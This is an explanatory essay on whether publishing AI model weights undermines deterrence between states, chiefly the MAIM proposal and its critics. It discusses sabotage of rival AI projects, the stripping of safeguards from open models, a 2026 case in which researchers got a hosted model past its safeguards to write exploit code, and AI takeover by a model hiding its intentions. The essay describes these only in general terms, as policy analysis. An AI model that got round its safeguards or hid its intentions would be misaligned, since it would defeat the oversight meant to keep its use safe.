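# Open-weight AI models and the limits of deterrence between AI powers

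## How threats against AI projects are meant to work, and what releasing weights means

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Deterrence between AI powers is the idea, from strategic studies, that governments would restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Publishing weights affects this kind of deterrence because a saboteur needs an ongoing project to target, and nobody can recall the copies of a model once its weights are public.

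The best-known plan for such deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Critics at several policy institutes responded within weeks, and the debate has continued since.

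### Denial and punishment

Deterring someone means making an act less attractive to them before they commit it. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For example, a country can arm a threatened neighbour so that a would-be invader sees that the invasion may fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as economic sanctions, that would leave the invader worse off even if it won. Military deployments can signal either. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* treats the ability to reinforce a region quickly as a signal of denial, and the posting of extra strike forces as a signal of punishment.

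Strategists tend to prefer denial to punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a scholarly article on denial strategies, gives several reasons. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, which is hard in domains such as cyberwarfare, while denial also works against unidentified attackers. A state can also demonstrate its defences in an exercise more easily than it can prove its willingness to retaliate. And if deterrence fails, the state can still fight with those defences. But denial has to be very effective, because an attacker that expects only delay or partial failure may well go ahead.

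### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is based on the fear that one state will gain sole control of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and his co-authors define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure those rivals, since nobody could enforce them once the state had superintelligence. According to the argument, rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it finishes, and a government that foresees this will hesitate to start.

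The ways a state can act against a rival's AI project form an escalation ladder, which runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step. It also helps an attacker who doubts that the milder methods will work and can only find out by trying them. The lower steps are forms of denial, because they aim at the project itself, while the wider hostilities at the top are a form of punishment.

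*Superintelligence Strategy* gives "intelligence recursion" as its main example of a red line, an act that would trigger the response. The term means fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing the research without human researchers. The paper singles out recursion because it could turn a short lead in time into a long lead in capability. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If automated research makes progress ten times faster, that lead equals five years of progress at the old rate, and a rival may no longer be able to tolerate the gap.

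The name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, puts the difference into a formula. Let V be what a state gains from a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy before it can answer, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of acting. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the gain has to exceed

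V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

before a strike pays. Take D as 100 and I as 10, figures chosen only for illustration. If the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, the threshold is 120; if the chance is one in ten, it is 1,000. Arsenals that can survive a first strike push π towards zero, and then no realistic prize is large enough.

The same paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) has no equivalent of D. Waiting is no longer the safe choice, because the state that comes second ends up with almost nothing and cannot strike back, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser is ruined too. MAIM can be read as an attempt to restore restraint earlier, while the leader's project is unfinished and still vulnerable.

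All this assumes that whoever develops advanced AI first will dominate completely. Wildeford and Delaney question that assumption in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, arguing that progress may be gradual, a rival that is behind may steal the leading model, and a nuclear power can probably protect its forces well enough to retaliate.

### What the threat needs

The most systematic test of the plan is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control, and its governance team shares the aim of stopping dangerous projects. It doubts that MAIM would do it. Drawing on the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr's work on deterrence, MIRI lists seven conditions for a successful threat, which come down to four requirements:

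- There is an identifiable project to aim at, and nobody can reach the forbidden result without crossing the red line.
- The deterring state can observe the line and can explain to others where it lies.
- The deterring state has an attack that works, and the target believes it would use it.
- The target weighs costs against gains, and on balance prefers restraint to being attacked.

Advanced AI development meets the first requirement fairly well for now, because it takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily. Wildeford and Delaney note that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or build underground.

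MIRI criticises the red line most. By the time a state has deployed AI systems capable of recursion, there may be very little time left to act. A country can also approach the line in small steps, none of which looks worth a war (the "salami slicing" problem familiar from Taiwan and Ukraine). A developer can get closer to it without aiming at automated research, because a model that is better at programming in general is usually better at AI research too. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after training. A foreign intelligence service has to judge the same things from outside. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's commentary for the magazine AI Frontiers, focuses on this difficulty.

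Hendrycks and his co-authors propose using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish the crossing of a line unless it can see the crossing, and for that it needs the inspections. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary AI projects or assets outside AI, but that would be coercion, with all its risks.

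MIRI's evidence on the means of attack is suggestive but thin. Developers track training runs closely and keep saved copies, so they can return to the last good copy after sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of those it could reach. AI hardware is more varied and scattered than those centrifuges were, and an operator who notices an attack can switch off the power. MIRI also reports on two tabletop exercises in which teams played the United States and China. The teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, admits that this is a limited sample.

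A determined government may accept some months' delay to its AI project if success would bring lasting dominance. MIRI concludes that MAIM would therefore have to rely on its most escalatory threats, attacks on things other than the AI project, and that this would replace a fairly stable form of deterrence with a much more dangerous one. Leaders' fear of wasting a huge investment helps the plan, but private firms do most of the development, and a government that is afraid of losing may let them continue.

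### Pre-emption and its limits

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) gave the fullest defence of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published that September. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. The paper's main objection is that critics had judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, had listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution of an attack and a retaliatory force that survives it, and had found most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on pre-emption. A state disrupts a project because the project looks like an imminent threat, so the state doesn't need a retaliatory force that can survive an attack. They also argue that the sabotage need not be traceable, because a government that expects its project to fail has reason to hold back regardless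 of who would sabotage it.

This answers much of the nuclear comparison and fits the literature on denial. It also makes the remaining weakness more important, because a threat of pre-emption deters only to the extent that the sabotage would work, while a threat of retaliation can deter even if it does nothing to prevent the original act. Attribution creates a tension too, since Hendrycks and Khoja want the early rungs of the ladder to signal that a state has crossed a line, and an anonymous breakdown in a data centre does not signal that clearly.

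They defend the means on practical grounds. They say that security at most laboratories is lax, that capable states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, and that protecting against all of this would take time a developer would rather spend on the race. On the red line, they write that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to yield superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive, and no rival has tested them. Wildeford and Delaney use nearly the same fact against the plan. If the United States might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China has to fear that answer when it considers sabotaging an American AI project, so the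 vague threat that protects power grids would also protect data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. They say the threat pushes that government towards less risky methods, makes it spend on protection, and reveals its intentions if it refuses every negotiation. This is a more modest claim than that threats will stop superintelligence, and it is easier to defend.

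Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and co-author of the earlier critique, later tried to quantify the dispute in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which breaks the argument into three steps. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reaches superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in his judgement). Given that, China attacks and sets American development back by at least six months (60 per cent). Given both, the United States backs down (60 per cent). The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's estimates, but they show how an argument can be unlikely to hold even when each step looks more likely than not.

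Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. Yet they think either might risk war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it were clear that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also suggest that the early stages of this process may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers, which would make it hard to say when the process began. An earlier paper by two of the three, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), was more favourable, presenting deterrence as a promising alternative to racing. But it warned that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles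 would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Some critics propose other approaches. MIRI wants red lines drawn much earlier, around advanced chip-making or the concentration of compute (the chips and computing time that training requires), which outsiders can observe more easily. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also make the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. This conflicts with the advice under MAIM that states not harden their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

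There is a reasonable case that sabotage could delay a large, concentrated project, but only a weak one that it could stop the project altogether. Nobody has shown that a government would give up its project just because it expected a delay.

Both sides agree that the danger lies in the gap between rivals' AI capabilities. Delaney notes that if China's systems stay nearly as good as America's, China has little reason to expect to be dominated and so little reason to attack. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay goes further, saying that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap. Publishing weights can also narrow the gap, for every country at once and for everyone else.

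### Weights and open-weight release

A model's weights are close to random when training starts. The developer's computers adjust them repeatedly as they process the training data, and by the end the weights hold whatever the model has learned to do. Training the most capable models takes an enormous amount of compute, but copying their weights takes only a file transfer. Anyone who has the file can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change how it behaves.

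With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to servers run by the developer or a licensed provider. Whoever runs the servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights gives up those controls. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* explains that even if the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, undoing that training takes little skill or money. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, already carries thousands of versions with the safeguards removed. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore treat release as irreversible, and would forbid it for models with an expert's skill in virology.

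Open-weight is a looser standard than open source. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) contrasts it with the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. That standard requires the training data and code as well as the weights, and most open-weight models fall short of it, often because the developer keeps its data private. The paper's examples of open-weight models are Meta's Llama series and the models of the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Someone with only the weights can still use a model or strip out its safeguards, though the missing data and code matter for rebuilding it or studying how it came about.

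A state with large data centres gets more out of a freely downloadable model than a small group does. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which includes the practical means to use it. A large model needs costly computing equipment to run, and running thousands of copies at once takes far more of it.

The frontier is the set of most capable models, including any that a laboratory keeps to itself. The capability floor is the level of ability that any actor can obtain because it is public, and each stronger open-weight release raises it. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models, puts it at only a few months. Warning time is the part of the lag in which others know about the capability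 and can still act. For example, if a laboratory builds a model with a dangerous new skill in January and announces it in April, and somebody publishes the weights of an equally skilled model in October, the lag is nine months, but anyone who relied on the announcement has only six months of warning.

### What is in dispute

Deterring only frontier AI projects may not be enough. MAIM targets the few projects that might produce a monopoly, and on a generous reading it can ignore less capable models. But the plan also requires dangerous capabilities to stay with rational actors, and as open-weight models improve, they may give those capabilities to people whom no threat can deter.

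If open models follow the frontier closely, governments may have too little time to negotiate, inspect or prepare defences before a capability is public. But a lead that lasts only a few months is also less worth fighting over. Which effect is larger depends on how long open models lag behind the frontier, and on whether that lag would stay short during a recursion.

According to Transformer, developers currently decide whether to publish weights on their own judgement, with no shared standards. A foreign government that wanted to prevent a release would have to know it was coming and make its threat before the upload. If it threatened the company, the company might not believe it. If it threatened the company's home state, that state might not control the company.

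## The view that public weights leave deterrence without a target

The most pessimistic view is that publishing a model's weights destroys any leverage other states had from threatening to sabotage it. Sabotage cannot remove a capability once copies are everywhere. The developer could not withdraw the model even if it wanted to, and some of the people who hold a copy will not care about threats. Much of the argument for this view draws on work by supporters of deterrence. In a summary of their strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence against rival states' bids for dominance, but nonproliferation against terrorism and AI agents that someone has let loose, meaning that governments should keep the capability out of the wrong hands.

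### Copies that no attack can remove

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for advanced AI, notes that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Once a model is public, a rival cannot usefully do either, because it cannot see who is running the model or reach all the copies.

The attacks on MAIM's escalation ladder would do little to stop the use of a model whose weights are already public. The covert attacks include stealing weights and degrading training runs, but public weights don't need to be stolen, and the training run is over by the time they are released. The overt attacks higher on the ladder would hurt the developer and might delay its next model, but the published model would keep working everywhere else.

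Nobody knows how many places run copies of open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can host a public model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and that users can run it on their own hardware. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a congressional report from November 2026 on American companies' use of Chinese models. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models, sent 60 per cent of its American traffic in August to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The congressional investigators warned that such figures could drastically understate real use, because OpenRouter's billing records don't cover models that companies run on their own machines.

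A government that wanted to eliminate a rival's public model would find copies in its own country. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot had released. If the United States destroyed every computer Moonshot owns, Anysphere's model would still run.

Earlier policy thinking assumed that few companies could afford to build powerful models and that the amount of computing gave officials an early indication of what a model might be able to do. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation (Kembery, 2024), called this the "Big Compute" paradigm. Under the same assumptions, a company that gave away the weights of such an expensive model would ruin itself financially. Kembery expected smaller, hidden, decentralised and open-weight models to undermine these assumptions. He has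 been largely right about open weights, since the Manhattan Institute now describes Chinese laboratories as the global default.

### How a public model shortens a setback

Public weights also make sabotage less effective against projects that keep their own weights private. A developer that loses its model can start again from the best public one, so sabotage can set it back only to that model's level of capability.

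The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures, and comes from no published source. Suppose that attackers destroy a project's weights, including every backup, but leave its chips intact. Let R be the time the developer would need to rebuild the model alone. Let L be the time it would need to regain its lead over the best public model if it started from that model. The developer takes the quicker route, so

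setback = the smaller of R and L.

If R is 12 months and L is 4, the setback falls from 12 months to 4. An attacker who wanted to delay the project by a year would have to succeed three times (at the start, after four months and after eight) instead of once. Each extra attempt also gives the developer another chance to identify the attacker and fix the vulnerability it used.

The result depends above all on the assumption that the developer can adopt a released model without time or effort. In practice, its engineers would have to fit an unfamiliar model to their own code, data and chips, and decide whether to trust it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that companies could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, to make stolen copies less useful. A laboratory in a hurry would have similar worries about a model that a rival had given away. If adoption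 takes A months, the setback becomes the smaller of R and A + L.

| Case | R | A | L | Setback with no public model | Setback with a public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free adoption | 12 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Slow adoption | 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Public models far behind | 12 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| A backup survives | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

*All figures are in months and are invented.*

Anysphere's use of Kimi K2.5 is evidence that a company can build a commercial product on a foreign public model. A frontier laboratory trying to recover its lead has a harder task, so A is probably above zero, though nobody has measured it. L depends on how far public models trail the frontier, which *Beyond the Binary* puts at a few months. The calculation also assumes the laboratory keeps its staff, data and knowledge of how it built the lost model.

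The last row matters most for MAIM. If developers can restore a saved copy, as MIRI expects, R is already short and a public model makes no difference. Public weights weaken only sabotage that would otherwise do serious damage, and it is uncertain whether attackers can do that much damage.

R may also be falling for reasons unrelated to openness. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a plausible range of about 5 to 13 months. At the average rate, matching a year-old model takes a little over a third of the computing the original needed. *Against racing to AGI* concludes from this sort of progress that a deterrence regime for AI is likely to be temporary because its target keeps changing.

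If destroying weights gains an attacker only four months, the attacker has a reason to target chips and electricity instead, which a developer can't download. Attacks on the chip supply could delay a developer far longer, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, but such threats are riskier to carry out and less credible. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, as Hendrycks and his co-authors note, so sabotage of one can pass for an accident, while an attack on a power station is much harder to disguise. A data centre may also serve ordinary customers, whom Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to spare. A state considering an overt attack also has to reckon with diplomatic damage and escalation, MIRI adds, which makes others doubt that it would attack. MIRI also doubts that missiles or drones would hit enough of the hardware to stop a project.

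Some attacks on hardware can stay hidden. The covert part of the MAIM ladder includes hacking that makes chips fail more often, and the paper also mentions insiders who tamper with chip factories. But such attacks seem unlikely to keep a large project idle for a year without the target noticing. If they can't, public models push a determined attacker towards the more dangerous end of the ladder, which makes the threat less believable.

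### Nobody who could comply

A threat can also work by persuading someone to stop. With a hosted model, the obvious person to persuade is the developer, who can switch the model off. In June 2026, one developer did so within hours.

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the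 Commerce Department sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards in this way (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

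Anthropic considered the finding minor and objected that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases, but it complied. Over the next two weeks it trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government restored access to Mythos for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* called the dispute an 18-day standoff.

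If Fable's weights had been public, the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter, but Anthropic could not have switched off other people's copies or added the new filter to them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, a government could pressure the big hosting companies and download sites. That would inconvenience ordinary users, but a foreign intelligence service or a careful criminal would already have the file.

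The order to Anthropic came from its own government, which had legal authority over it. The episode is good evidence that a hosted model has an owner who can be made to stop, but it does not show whether a foreign threat would have had the same effect.

It is also unclear how much the suspension achieved. When Anthropic ran the exploit test on eight other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration as Fable. One was Kimi K2.7, from the same series as the open-weight K2.5. If K2.7's weights are public too, anyone could have obtained that ability throughout the 18 days. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it supported the company's case against the order. But the problem is general, because withdrawing a hosted model removes only the abilities that the capability floor has not yet reached.

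### Holders whom threats do not move

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that MAIM, their own plan, requires that destabilising capabilities "be restricted to rational actors", a condition that public weights seem to break. They are writing about smuggled chips, which they worry rogue regimes or extremist groups could acquire in large numbers, but the reasoning also applies to weights. Clear warnings and a well-understood escalation ladder are useful only against someone who pays attention to them.

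MIRI lists a similar condition, which requires only that the target take costs and consequences into account at all, and nearly every government does. The MAIM paper's example of a group outside the state system is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Its members had limited expertise, and the fear is that a similar group with a capable model would need even less.

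The paper therefore says that releasing weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than theft by a rival superpower. It describes such weights, once public, as "irreversibly proliferated". A superpower can still be deterred from using a model it steals, whereas terrorists are far more likely to build a biological weapon.

The authors worry much less about theft by states, so they advise against trying to secure laboratories against it. The attempt could take years and would drive out the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They would rather build security that stops well-resourced terrorists and employees who leak on principle. When a company publishes its weights, those same people can get them anyway.

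Some holders may do harm without being hostile to anyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. They concede that early attempts failed, including ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed to cause harm. *Against racing to AGI* cites a lesson from nuclear security, that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". The paper applies the lesson to deterrence between states, where the people who need to get the word are officials and officers in a chain of command, whereas a public model has an unknown number of holders who answer to nobody.

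A public model's safeguards are easy to remove, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns about the few highly motivated users who would do so. It also warns that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A release can therefore make some hosted models less secure.

This argument applies only to dangerous models. The MAIM paper acknowledges that releases have clear benefits and can help safety research, and it calls for weighing costs and benefits case by case. A model that gives terrorists no real help does not break the rational-actor condition, however many of them download it. The evidence on how much public models already help terrorists is mixed.

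### Punishing misuse instead

The main objection to the pessimistic view is that governments can still punish one another for what they do with a public model. Nuclear deterrence has never required removing the other side's missiles. If a state used a downloaded model to attack a power grid, the victim could respond with sanctions, a cyberattack or military force, just as it could if the attacker had written the software itself. The attacker's territory, trade and armed forces would be as exposed to retaliation as they were before the model was released.

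This objection is sound for most states, so publication rules out denial for the published model but leaves punishment available. The objection probably holds for large companies too, since their assets and executives are within reach of the law.

Deterrence is weaker against a government that is already isolated. North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, according to the MAIM paper, despite heavy sanctions. Fear of retaliation may well keep it from attempting something much worse, but it has not stopped the thefts, and better tools would presumably lead to more of them. The threat of punishment does very little to deter a terrorist who expects to die or to prevent a person from letting an agent loose by mistake.

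Punishment also depends on knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that attacks carried out with AI may be harder to trace, and that an adversary who expects to stay anonymous has more reason to attack. Public weights add to this difficulty because somebody who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no record with any provider. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and an investigator could in principle use such records to link an attack to an account. Without them, investigators would have to work from the traces of the attack itself, as they do with conventional hacking, sometimes successfully.

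Punishment is also of little use against the danger MAIM was designed for. A state that had already achieved lasting dominance would have little to fear from penalties, so the plan relies on stopping the project early. But no state could achieve such dominance just by downloading model weights that all its rivals have too. It would have to build a better model than the public one, which would require large data centres that other states can still find and attack.

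## The view that deterrence need only govern the frontier

Open-weight releases may weaken deterrence less than pessimists fear if a bid for dominance still requires large data centres. Governments could ignore the models that are already public and direct their threats at the few sites where someone might develop more capable ones.

### What a copy of the weights does not provide

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It also took 246 million hours of computing on H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit in such estimates. These figures are rough because they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The same training would take about three and a half months on 100,000 H100s and 28 years on 1,000.

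A developer also has to find out what is worth training. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer who starts from public weights may save money by building on the last training run, but still has to do the experiments behind the next improvement.

A recursion would need hardware even after training, because each AI researcher is a running copy of a model that occupies chips for as long as it works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 2.2 million. OpenAI divided its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. A group with 1,000 of these chips could download the same public model as a large laboratory but would have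 less than a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity to run it.

Facilities of that size are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building, mostly from satellite images. The analysts used the movement of cooling fans and the cars parked outside to judge that one building was working at full capacity. By August 2026 they put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. But nobody was hiding Horinger, where construction began with an official ceremony. Pictures of cooling towers also can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing.

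### The gap between American and Chinese training runs

Researchers compare training runs by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips carry out. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported in October that the largest Chinese runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model appeared to have passed 10²⁶. The largest run Epoch knew of anywhere in September 2026 was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times the Chinese figure.

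| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Date of estimate | Quality of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | 5 × 10²⁶ | September 2026 | Based on vague company statements |
| Grok-3 | United States | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Mid-2025 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Mid-2025 | Speculative |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | Low precision |
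| Doubao-pro | China | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | High precision |

*All estimates are Epoch AI's.*

These numbers are imprecise. The figure for GLM-4-Plus is higher than the one ChinaTalk gives for the largest Chinese runs, and when Epoch AI has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The American maximum may also be too low, since several developers disclose too little for anyone to estimate their training compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, puts the largest American models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would make the ratio 65 to 1.

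A ratio of 25 or 65 overstates the difference in what the models can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Chinese laboratories often use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the network for any one task. ChinaTalk points out that counting training operations understates what such models can do. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026.

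The total stock of chips matters more for future training runs than the size of past runs. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad (cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*). In January 2026, Chinese executives described American infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a smaller gap, with three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But it counted machines by location, and companies can rent them from another country.

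Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet it could in theory complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four months, if Huawei devoted every chip to it and the chips worked as efficiently as H100s. China therefore probably has the computing capacity for a run of that size, though it would have to delay a good deal of other work. The important point for deterrence is that such a run would need a site like Horinger, which foreign analysts can watch and a foreign state could attack.

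### Alexander's six months

Scott Alexander made a version of this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He is writing about AI takeover and misuse rather than threats between states, but his reasoning rests on the same distinction between using a model and building one. He was among those who objected when OpenAI planned in 2016 to publish its work. He says they imagined AI at the time as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening because people who hold open weights can use a model but can't improve on it.

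He adds that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years, and expects this to continue. If the closed models are aligned (that is, they reliably do what their developers intend) and an open one turns out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have had six months to warn people and prepare. Even then, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers.

The claim that holders can't improve a model is too strong, because fine-tuning makes a model better at chosen tasks. Anysphere, for example, turned a public Chinese model into a commercial coding tool. But this kind of improvement doesn't advance the frontier, and the argument only requires that holders can't do that. The argument also assumes that the closed models are aligned, which is a bigger problem. Alexander himself says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and a six-month lead doesn't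 give anyone an AI they can rely on if the leading model is untrustworthy.

Alexander would wait before acting on misuse by criminals and terrorists. He thinks governments resist preparing for a threat but react strongly after an incident, so campaigners should press for early action only where the first incident would already be too late. He puts AI takeover in that category, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it could win. He leaves out hacking, because he expects the damage to come in stages and governments to ban open weights long before it became intolerable. He is somewhat more worried about biology. Still, the median death toll in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and he argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and provoke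 a ban. He concedes that there may be no small attack before a catastrophic one, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast.

A further difficulty, which he doesn't discuss, is that a ban after the first incident would stop the next release but would not remove the model the attacker used. Waiting makes sense only if the world can tolerate the models already public at that point.

### Amodei's ranking of the dangers

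Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is also concerned mainly with the frontier. In July 2026 Anthropic published his reply to an industry letter in favour of open weights. He most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes the weights. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its Ministry of State Security.

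He ranks misuse (cyberattacks and biological attacks) second, along with models that have serious alignment problems. In these cases he does think open weights can be riskier than closed ones, for much the same reasons as the pessimists. But he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because such attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses.

Amodei's remedies also concentrate on what it takes to build a model. He would end sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He would also act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, because it lets Chinese laboratories get more out of their chips. Only his third measure, mandatory safety testing before release, deals with misuse directly. It would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open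 or closed, and he acknowledges that it would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

Anthropic sells access to hosted models and would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Amodei denies that this is his motive, and his opposition to a ban on open weights gives his denial some support. His argument that a secret military model is the worst case does not depend on his motives, and if it is right, controlling the publication of weights does nothing to address that case.

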